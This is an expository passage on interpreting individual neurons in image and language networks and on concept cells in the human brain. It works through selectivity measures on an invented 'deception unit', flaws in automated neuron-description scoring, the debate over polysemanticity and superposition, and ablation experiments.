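No cleverer method of prediction can guarantee a smaller worst error, because each has a worst error at least as large on some neural network function with the same two extremes. This is a worst-case result, so the extremes may still be informative about typical trained units. The result also applies to natural top examples if they are all the researcher knows.

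In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how much people learn from the images in practice. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering part of the photograph. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Online participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought activated it more. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

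| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesized | 67% |
| Natural top examples, or other combinations | 66–67% |

Participants therefore did a little better with synthesized images than with none, and no better than with ordinary top examples. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63% without knowing anything about the unit. The two researchers who designed the task did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the public. The squares had a fixed size, and the images might have helped more with finer changes to the photographs. But the test was easier in one respect, because every photograph was itself one of the unit's strongest activators, so participants never had to predict the unit's response to an ordinary input.

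### The deception unit

Wherever the label comes from, the researcher needs to measure how well it fits, and one number is rarely enough. As an invented example, suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 passages, 1,000 of them about deception, and a unit responds to the passages as follows.

| Response | Mean activation | Passages | About deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 100 | 95 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 49,900 | 405 |
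| None | 0 | 950,000 | 500 |

Anyone who read the top few dozen passages would call this a deception unit. *Precision* and *recall* test that label at a chosen threshold $t$:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{deception} \mid a > t), \qquad \text{recall} = P(a > t \mid \text{deception}),$$

where $a$ is the activation. They measure selectivity and coverage respectively. If $t$ lies between the weak and strong responses, precision is 95/100, or 95%, and recall is 95/1,000, or 9.5%. If any response counts, recall rises to 50% and precision falls to 500/50,000, or 1%. No threshold makes this unit a good detector of deception.

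The unit does not activate on half of the deception passages, so its inactivity is only weak evidence that a passage is not about deception. Deception is the subject of 0.1% of all passages and about 0.05% of those that don't activate the unit. Someone using the unit to detect deception could therefore conclude from its inactivity only that deception was about half as likely as before.

Two other common measures need no threshold. *Class-conditional mean activity selectivity*, or CCMAS, compares the average response to the concept, $\mu_D$, with the average response to everything else, $\mu_{\text{other}}$:

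$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_D - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_D + \mu_{\text{other}}}.$$

The unit's average response is 1.15 for deception passages and 0.025 for the rest, which gives a CCMAS of 0.96 out of 1. The unit misses half of the deception passages, but the score is still high because the unit does not respond to most of the other passages, which makes its average for deception 46 times its average for the rest.

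Quian Quiroga's team used the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, to test whether cells responded to the same person across different photographs. Here, the AUC is the probability that a random deception passage activates the unit more than a random other passage, with ties counting half. It is 0.73 for this unit, where chance is 0.5. This is well below the CCMAS because the 500 deception passages on which the unit is silent tie with nearly all of the other passages.

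The strong responses come from 0.2% of the passages that activate the unit. If all responses within each range are equal, they supply 3.9% of the summed activation (1,000 of 25,950). They supply 44% of the summed squared activation (10,000 of 22,475), because squaring gives large values more weight. A researcher could therefore honestly report that the deception label covers either a small part of this unit's activity or nearly half of it, so a report should state how it measures activity.

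| Measure | Value | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on the 100 strongest passages | 10 | Response |
| Precision of strong responses | 95% | Selectivity |
| Precision of all responses | 1% | Selectivity at a lower threshold |
| Recall of strong responses | 9.5% | Coverage |
| Deception passages that leave the unit silent | 50% | Coverage |
| CCMAS | 0.96 | Selectivity and coverage mixed, and blind to much of the silence |
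| AUC | 0.73 | Selectivity and coverage mixed |
| Strong responses' share of summed activation | 3.9% | Response: how much of the activity these passages account for |
| Strong responses' share of summed squared activation | 44% | Response, with large activations weighted more heavily |

These numbers all come from one unit, so they are not evidence about localisation. They are not evidence about use either. The two shares don't measure importance, because a later layer could ignore every activation below 1 or add up thousands of small ones. We also can't tell from the shares whether the weak responses are noise or carry information of their own.

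### Real units that score high and low at once

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found the same disagreement in a real network. They recorded units in the last hidden layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. Some earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same kind of object, while others had used CCMAS.

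By those standards, the network had many selective units. Of the 2,239 units the team analysed in one layer, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, though only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One of the best examples, in a neighbouring layer, seemed to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarchs, and its CCMAS was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the collection. The rest were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 did not activate the unit at all.

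Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which the unit would work best as a detector, measured by *informedness*, which is recall minus the share of non-monarch images above the threshold. The butterfly unit reached 0.82, but more than 99% of the images above that threshold did not show monarchs. Both figures can be true because monarchs are so rare in the collection that even a small share of the other images far outnumbers them. The researchers call the 99% figure a false-alarm rate, but that term usually means the share of all non-monarch images that pass the threshold, which cannot exceed 18% if informedness is 0.82. Similarly, the deception unit's informedness is highest, at 0.45, when any response counts as a detection, but 99% of the passages that activate it are about something else.

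The researchers accept that whether to call the unit a butterfly detector is partly a matter of terminology, but they think the name implies more than the unit can do. They suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If so, its poor scores apply only to the label "monarch", and it might score much better with the right label, perhaps a pattern of colour that monarchs share with other things. All of these measures depend on a list of candidate concepts, so a unit can look unselective because the list lacks the concept it responds to. The coverage figures may be too favourable, though, because the team left out the photographs that AlexNet had misclassified.

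None of the AlexNet units that the researchers examined separated one class perfectly from all the others. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Bowers, defends localist theories and had found such units in small networks trained to recall lists of words. He thinks that networks develop dedicated units when they have to hold several items in memory at once, because overlapping patterns would blend. AlexNet identifies one image at a time, so this explanation would not lead us to expect dedicated units in it. The team acknowledges that the results may instead differ because the networks differ in size.

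They also tested synthesized images by asking volunteers whether a panel of 100 images for one unit showed a common object. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the units in the output layer, but for only 4% and 3% of the units in two hidden layers. Even for those hidden units, the object people named usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a simple example of why precision and recall both fail on their own. A unit responds to two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so the right label is "pet". Precision is perfect for "pet", but also for "animal", since everything that activates the unit is an animal. Recall is perfect for "pet", but also for "dog", since every dog activates it. The paper uses the two names the other way round,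 because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's response.

A person who checks a label against the top examples measures only precision, and so can't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests based on this problem and applied them to 18 measures. They took the correct labels for a unit and either deleted half of them at random or doubled their number by adding labels to random inputs. A reliable measure should give the altered labels a lower score. Only five measures passed both tests, including correlation, the overlap between the label and the response (their intersection divided by their union), and the F1 score, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$. AUC failed whichever way round they calculated it. Most failures occurred when the concept was rare, because the many inputs that neither contain the concept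 nor activate the unit dominated the score. Concepts that matter for safety are often rare, so a high AUC alone is not enough evidence that a unit represents deception.

### Descriptions written and scored by language models

People can't read top examples for every unit in a large network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the method. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation of each token, and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4 sees only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a$ and the real ones $a$:

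$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, \hat a)}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_{\hat a}}.$$

The score depends on where the new text comes from. Random excerpts show how well the description fits the neuron's ordinary behaviour, but most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no strong responses. The OpenAI team therefore also used a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, known as top-and-random scoring. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) notes that this mixture penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so it tends to accept descriptions that are too broad.

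The deception unit shows how large the effect can be. If each passage is one data point, and the description "deception" predicts 1 for the 1,000 deception passages and 0 for the rest, the correlation between these predictions and the unit's activation is 0.24 over the whole corpus. If the sample is instead five of the strong passages and five random ones, all five strong passages will concern deception about three-quarters of the time. In those cases the correlation will be 1 or very close to it, because the random passages will almost certainly concern other things and produce little or no response.

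A much broader description, "wrongdoing", would score almost as well on the same ten passages. Suppose it applies to the 1,000 deception passages and to 9,000 others that activate the unit no more than average. Its correlation over the whole corpus is then only 0.08, a third of the correlation for "deception". But five random passages will rarely include any of the extra 9,000, so both descriptions usually get the same near-perfect score on the small test.

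Even with top-and-random scoring, the scores were mostly low. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited 300 of the best-scoring descriptions and found an average F1 score of only 0.56. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling method. In their tests on units with known meanings, correlation was the best measure for picking out the right description, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

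Later methods changed the test, partly to save money. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that it could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its scorer answers yes-or-no questions instead of predicting a number for every token. In *detection*, the scorer reads an excerpt and judges whether it fits the description. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit. The group drew active excerpts from the whole range of activations instead of only the top, which makes the test harder for a description that fits only the strongest responses. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used such methods to argue that sparse autoencoder features are much easier to interpret than neurons.

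The new tests also have a weakness, which Chen found by looking for ways to pass them without reading the description. In the fuzzing data that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features, 91% of the active excerpts had the feature's strongest response at the centre. A rule that answered yes whenever the central token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive excerpts, compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the original scoring. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on inactive excerpts were in random places instead, the rule would still score about 88%.

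The 2023 data had a similar problem. OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts for each neuron first. A rule that predicted activity throughout those five and none anywhere else scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it wasn't using this rule. But a method can beat GPT-4 on this test with information about which excerpts are active and none about which words in them matter.

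The descriptions still clearly carried information. Chen built a cleaner test from ordinary web text, placing the strongest response at a random position in each excerpt. On this test, a commercial model scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. The same model had scored 0.478 on the stored excerpts, but the clean excerpts were also longer and included more random text, so the central position may not explain the whole drop. Chen did not find that the flaw changed which features scored best, although the test covered only 49 features. Comparing a score with the score from shuffled descriptions on the same text is simple and would expose most of these shortcuts.

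Another precaution is to run the whole procedure on an untrained network. Chen notes that automated scores can be high even for sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which resembles the result for random directions in BERT. A description can predict a unit's activations well when the unit reflects patterns in the text itself, such as the presence of a particular word, rather than anything the network learned in training.

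More recent work has broadened both the descriptions and the evidence for them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to describe polysemantic neurons, but still scores the result by the correlation between predicted and real activations, on text the describing models had not seen. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) returns to human judges, and criticizes existing human studies for typically showing judges only the inputs that activate a unit most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) had made the same criticism about image networks, and proposed describing a neuron by several concepts, each with its own weight. For the deception unit, such a description might give a large weight to deception and smaller weights to whatever the 49,495 other weakly activating passages have in common, if anything.

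## Reading the weak responses as well as the strong ones

A unit's weak responses are too numerous to read one by one, so a researcher has to sample them. The procedure is to divide the range of activations into bands, draw some inputs from each band, label them without seeing the activations, and plot

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{activation in the band})$$

from the lowest band to the highest. Goh and colleagues made plots like this for three units in CLIP, labelling more than 1,500 images by hand. Hiding the activations is worth the trouble, because anyone who knows that an image activated the unit strongly is more likely to find a connection.

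The choice of bands can change the answer. Goh's team noted that activations tend to become exponentially rarer towards the top of the range. Suppose a unit's non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution with mean $s$, and a researcher records a million of them. The largest will be about $s \ln 10^6 \approx 13.8s$. Only about 1,000 will be stronger than half of that, but 500,000 will be stronger than the median, which is about 5% of the way up the range. A claim that the unit is specific in "the top half of its range" could therefore refer to either the 1,000 or the 500,000.

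Each band also needs enough labels. If a concept appears in 1% of the inputs in a band, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. A small share can still be informative if the concept is rare. Only 0.8% of the invented deception unit's weak responses were to passages about deception, but that is eight times the rate in the whole corpus.

In a plot of this kind, the weak responses may be to less clear examples of the same concept. A dog unit, for instance, might respond weakly to a dog in the distance or half hidden by a sofa. The label is then correct, and the unit covers more of the concept than its top examples suggest. The weak responses may also be to related concepts. CLIP's Barack Obama unit responds weakly to Michelle Obama, for example, and its morning unit to pictures of breakfast, so a label based on the strongest responses is too narrow. A third possibility is that the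 inputs have no obvious connection to the concept, in which case it helps to compare the band with a random sample of inputs. If the two look alike, the weak responses may be noise, but if the band contains mostly some other kind of input, the unit may have a second role.

### Do concept cells respond in degrees?

Neuroscientists have asked whether a concept cell is either on or off or responds more weakly to things that are close to its preferred item. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) found that the cells were nearly binary. Their patients saw three pictures of each person, read the person's name, and heard a computer speak it. Each stimulus came up 30 times, compared with six in many earlier experiments. Of 450 units in six patients, 35 responded to at least one identity.

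Most stimuli either left a responsive unit at its baseline or drove it close to its maximum. When two pictures of the same person both produced a response, the strengths differed significantly in only 20% of pairs. The researchers also tried to tell from the strength of a single response which picture the patient had just seen. This worked better than chance for seven of the 35 units, and for eight when they reduced each response to "on" or "off". The strength therefore seems to have carried little extra information about the picture. Strength differed more often between a picture and a written name, in 35% of pairs, and timing differed in 44%.

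Thirty showings can reveal large differences but not small ones. One hippocampal unit rose from 3.65 spikes per second to 14.19 for the actor Jackie Chan, with a standard deviation of 5.66. If that is the variation from one showing to the next, a comparison of two pictures has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

$$2.8 \times 5.66 \times \sqrt{2/30} \approx 4.1$$

spikes per second, which is 39% of the rise. With six showings it would have to be 9.2, or nearly the whole response. So the experiment is a great improvement on its predecessors, but if the unit responded a quarter less to one picture than to another, the test would miss this more often than not.

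Reber, Mackay and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe*. Their 25 patients saw 100 pictures from ten categories and decided whether each showed something natural or man-made. The team ranked the pictures by how strongly they made each unit fire, using the 211 units that responded to four or more pictures. Firing varied from picture to picture, which they took as support for a "semantic tuning curve" and against an all-or-nothing code.

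This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ranking produces a falling curve even when a unit responds equally to every picture. Suppose the Jackie Chan unit responded equally on average to four pictures, and researchers averaged ten showings of each. The averages would still differ by chance, and after ranking, the expected rises above baseline would be about 12.4, 11.1, 10.0 and 8.7 spikes per second. The unit would seem to respond 30% less to its fourth picture than to its first. Reber's team acknowledge that their ranking guarantees an effect of rank. They designed the study to test how cells adapt when one picture follows a similar one, and the ranking is not a problem for that purpose.

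The curves also describe only 211 of the 785 units that responded to at least one picture, or about a quarter. These are the least selective units, because a unit that responds to a single picture out of 100 has no curve to plot.

The adaptation result is a reason to be careful with weak responses. When a picture followed another from the same category, units in the amygdala fired less for their second and third best pictures, but about as much as they otherwise would for their best one. In the other regions, including the hippocampus, the response to the best picture also dropped. An amygdala unit's tuning curve therefore depends partly on the order of the pictures, which affects its weaker responses more than its strongest one.

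*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) describes a more direct test. A computer analysed the cells' firing while the patient was still looking at pictures. When a picture produced a response, the program chose further pictures by how similar they were to it in meaning, a method called closed-loop search. The team found that concept cells had graded tuning curves, which varied in width between cells and were steepest in the hippocampus. Across the whole population, continuous measures of similarity in meaning predicted the activity better than categories did.

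The choice of pictures could produce either answer from the same cell. Suppose that a cell's response falls with distance in meaning, $d$, from its best item as

$$r(d) = e^{-d^2/2}.$$

Three pictures of the best item are all at distance 0, so the cell responds fully to each. If every other person in the experiment is at distance 3 or more, the cell responds to them at about 1% of its maximum or less, and the researchers will report a binary code. With a closed-loop search, they would instead find items at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, measure responses of 88%, 61% and 32%, and report a graded code.

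An all-or-nothing cell can also look graded when its responses are averaged. If a picture of Jennifer Aniston's co-star brings her to mind on four showings out of ten, and the cell fires fully on those four, its average response will be 40% of the maximum. A cell that fires at 40% every time would have the same average, but we can tell the two apart by looking at their responses to individual showings.

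Most of the apparent conflict goes away once the two questions are separated, because a cell can respond alike to every picture of one person and still respond more weakly to related people. Steep tuning in the hippocampus also fits Rey's results, since 19 of the 35 responsive units were there. The remaining conflict comes from a comparison that Rey and colleagues made with older recordings, in which the same unit had responded to two different identities. Only 14% of those pairs differed significantly in response strength, which is hard to reconcile with broad tuning curves. But a pair counted only if both pictures passed the response threshold, which excludes the faintest responses. The closed-loop search is better suited to finding intermediate responses, so the case for graded tuning between related items now seems stronger.

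### A CLIP unit that changes its meaning

Researchers can run the full procedure on an artificial unit. Goh and colleagues did this with a CLIP unit they call the East Africa neuron, although the country name that activates it most is Ghana, in West Africa. They labelled more than 400 images from across its range of activation. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images related to ethnicity. It was the first unit they had studied closely in which the medium and strong responses were so distinct.

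One explanation is that the unit responds to evidence that a picture comes from a particular region. Flags are rare but strong evidence, while almost any picture of a person contains weak evidence in the person's appearance. If the activation tracks the logarithm of how much more common a cue is in pictures from the region than in others, a flag that is 1,000 times as common would score $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, and a cue that is five times as common would score $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. The unit would then have one meaning throughout, and its weak responses would indicate the region with less certainty. This explains the unit's behavior well, but it doesn't remove the problem for anyone using the unit, because a high threshold would pick out pictures of African flags and maps, while a lower one would mostly pick out people by ethnicity.

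The responses of CLIP's "mental illness" unit change less abruptly. Words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "psychology" activate it strongly, and sad faces, drugs and the names of ordinary negative emotions activate it more weakly. These weaker responses seem to be useful too, since the unit helps the model distinguish healthy from unhealthy versions of an emotion. Goh's team found similar secondary roles in units whose strongest responses have nothing to do with emotion. A unit for prisons helps represent "persecuted", and one that responds most strongly to question marks helps represent "curious", though the top examples would not suggest either role.

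### How much of a unit's effect is at the top

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, measured how much the rest of the range matters to the network. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how the change affected the classifier on every image. For unit $k$ and image $x$, the impact is

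$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta \text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2},$$

where $\Delta \text{Acc}$ is the accuracy that the unit adds and $\Delta L$ is the change it makes to the loss, the network's measure of its own error. Each is a fraction of the network's total over all the images. A positive impact means that the unit helps. They then ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring their signs, from the top down.

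| Images that activate the unit most | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

One popular method describes a unit using only the 15 images that activate it most strongly, which on average account for about a quarter of one percent of the unit's impact. So a description can be accurate about those images and still leave out nearly everything the unit does.

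Each of the top 100 images has on average about 7.6 times the impact of a typical image. Impact also becomes more concentrated in the most active images with depth. In the first layer it is spread almost evenly over all the images, but in the last group of layers the less active half contributes only 15%. People mostly want to name units in late layers, so the table is a little more encouraging for them than the average suggests.

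Ignoring the signs probably makes the weak responses look more important than they are. Suppose a unit helps by 10 on each of 100 images, and on the other 49,900 it helps by 0.1 half the time and hurts by 0.1 half the time. The top 100 images would contribute all of the unit's net benefit, but only 17% of the total when signs are ignored. Switching a unit off can also disturb the network on images where the unit was doing nothing distinctive, because zero is an unusual value for a unit that is nearly always somewhat active. Correcting for either problem is unlikely to raise the 1.5% to most of the effect, but the exact figures depend on the method.

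Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts that fits the whole range:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x).$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is in the image. It comes either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does. A regression first selects promising concepts. A search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops earlier if another concept would barely improve the fit.

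Two units in the last group of layers show what weaker responses can reveal. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, but to different kinds at different levels. Unit 136 responds most strongly to snow scenes, and its description starts with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. At lower activations, it responds to dogs and similar animals, which the older methods missed. Oikarinen and Weng treat these as two distinct roles. Sled dogs are an obvious possible link, but a description fitted to the activations can't show whether that link explains why one unit responds to both.

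Fitting the whole range improved the descriptions a lot, but they still weren't good. In ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, the sums that used SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on 10,000 new images, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the unit's activations with the predicted ones and checked how well the classifier's results held up. On a scale where a constant average value scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the new descriptions scored 0.07 and the older ones 0.02 or less. The list of concepts may have lacked whatever the weak responses track, or much of the weak range may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

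### The case that most units have one main job

By 2023 many researchers had given up on describing units in language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the median unit of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of units were interpretable by its most generous measure. Both figures come from the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project. Sparse autoencoders offered a way around the problem, but weak responses in their features can also be ambiguous. If the directions of two features overlap with a cosine of 0.3, a strength of 10 in one gives a reading of 3 along the other. The autoencoder has to learn to suppress that reading, so a weak response can be a remnant of another feature.

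Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up too early. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

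A pole is one sign of a unit's activation. In CLIP, pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags gave the Trump unit a strongly negative sum, but after ReLU, later layers received only a zero. Many recent language models instead compute

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}},$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the unit's inputs. When $g$ is very negative, the activation is close to zero. When $g$ is large, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on $u$, and later layers receive both. It makes sense to examine the two signs separately, but the choice affects the count. If every unit had one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, 100% of poles would have one job and 100% of units would have two.

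Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure. He says it depends heavily on how far down the weak activations one counts. A Titanic unit, for example, responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In his experience, counting such responses adds related functions more often than it makes a unit unintelligible. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He also mentions the choice between percentiles and fractions of the strongest activation. As the exponential example shows, this choice can change the number of responses counted by a factor of hundreds.

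Some apparently unrelated responses turned out to be tool errors. The Titanic unit seemed to have extra functions because the software analyzed only the preceding text, and in many of those cases the next word was "boat".

### Growth or superposition

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which units grow during training the way a branch puts out smaller branches. One unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the unit polysemantic.

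Goh and colleagues, including Cammarata, had noticed something similar in 2021. One CLIP unit responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. They called such units "conjoined" and suggested that the units might be left over from a stage of training when the network could not yet tell these things apart. They also thought superposition might explain them.

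Superposition predicts a different pattern. If a network groups concepts because they rarely interfere, many other groupings would have worked as well, so which concepts share a unit is almost no evidence about meaning. Cammarata argues that this is wrong for InceptionV1, which supplied the best-known examples. Its last layer had almost no interpretable units. When he retrained it with newer architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. The retrained network had no additional units, so a shortage of units can't have been the whole problem. A defender of superposition could reply that a better architecture might change how many concepts the last layer has to hold.

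He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, one unit would cover many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate units for each, but units did not combine unrelated things. This is the most direct evidence against superposition in these networks, because superposition should be worst where units are scarcest.

The old examples are now in dispute. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog units, and they took it as a case of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads the combination back out, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now also thinks that the unit for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape common to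 both. Goh's team had considered a shared feature in 2021 and rejected it, because feature visualization of the unit produced a whole cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. It would be simple and useful to test the unit on a plain V and on a cat's face with the V covered.

The weak point of the growth account is that people judge relatedness after seeing the responses, and a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. A blind test would be more convincing. Judges could rate how closely pairs of responses are related without knowing which pairs come from the same unit and which have been shuffled between units. If units grow by adding responses related to those they already have, the real pairs should score higher. Researchers could also save copies of the network during training and check whether each new response is closely related to an existing one.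 Cammarata says he has watched units grow in this way, and that it holds everywhere he has looked.

The dispute mainly affects where to look for a single unit's unexpected weak responses. If he is right, the inputs that cause them should be close in spelling, shape or subject to those that cause strong responses, and a researcher can search there first. If superposition is right, they could be anything. Either way, the weak responses are false alarms for anyone who wants to detect only the main concept. For example, a unit that responds to "iy" is a poor detector of home repairs, even if there is an orderly explanation for how it came to respond that way.

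Other researchers are divided about the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% figure, because someone could know what most units mainly do and still have almost no idea how billions of connections combine them to produce an answer.

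Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November. Cammarata is on the team, so this is not an independent check. They grouped each unit's responses by what the unit was doing in the network at the time, and called each group a mode. Most units had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. They accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a Colorado unit with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also found, partly by removing weak activations and testing the effect, that they could describe stronger activations more precisely and that the model depended on them more.

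Their written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison, since random text usually has little to do with the unit's subject. When they substituted predicted activations for real ones in the strong part of the range, they undid 73% of the ablation damage that could be undone. The corresponding score over the whole range in ResNet-50 was 0.07. Because the models and measures differ, the gap isn't a fair measure of progress, but its direction is what one would expect if most of the difficulty is in the weak responses.

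Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of the argument about relatedness by looking at what a unit contributes to the model's output. One unit in a version of the language model Llama 3.1 responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. The inputs look unrelated, but the unit makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of the unit's inputs didn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is good evidence that many units have simpler effects on the output than their inputs suggest. The inputs are still mixed, though, so someone who took this unit's activation as a sign of religious text would sometimes be wrong.

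The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), announces a labelling study of the 90% claim but doesn't yet report it. It also raises a problem with measuring selectivity in *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of units, called experts. A unit in an expert that receives mostly legal text will respond mostly to legal text, whatever its own weights are. In two such models, units looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. Cammarata reports that models with and without experts look roughly alike, which suggests that routing is not the whole explanation. inneratom-ai has not yet run the clustering check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used,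 where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

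## Testing which responses the model depends on

The measurements so far show when a unit responds, but not whether the rest of the network uses the response. To test that, a researcher has to change the response and see whether the network's behaviour changes. The researcher can switch off a whole unit on every input, or keep every unit but let only the strongest activations through on each input. In experiments that switched off whole units, selective units seemed surprisingly unimportant. Recent experiments that kept only the strongest activations suggest that language models depend mostly on their neurons' strong responses, at least when predicting ordinary text.

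### Removing one unit

Ari Morcos and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of the first kind in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They trained image classifiers, held one unit at a time at a fixed value, and measured how much accuracy fell. They also scored each unit's selectivity using the same comparison of average responses as CCMAS. Removing a highly selective unit reduced accuracy about as little as removing one that responded to many classes, so selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites this work in explaining why researchers began to look beyond individual neurons.

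In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Lucas Hayne and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units from AlexNet and three other image classifiers. They found only a weak relationship between the units that linear probes ranked as important and the units whose removal most reduced performance. A combination of selectivity and average activity predicted the reduction better. The invented deception unit would score low on that combined measure, because it is inactive on 95% of passages.

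A network may use a unit even if removing it does little damage, because other units may be doing the same job. Suppose ten units each add 1 to a classifier's score for "cat", and "cat" beats the next best answer by 4.5. Removing any one unit leaves a lead of 3.5, so the answer stays the same and every unit looks unnecessary. Removing five puts "cat" behind by 0.5, which changes the answer.

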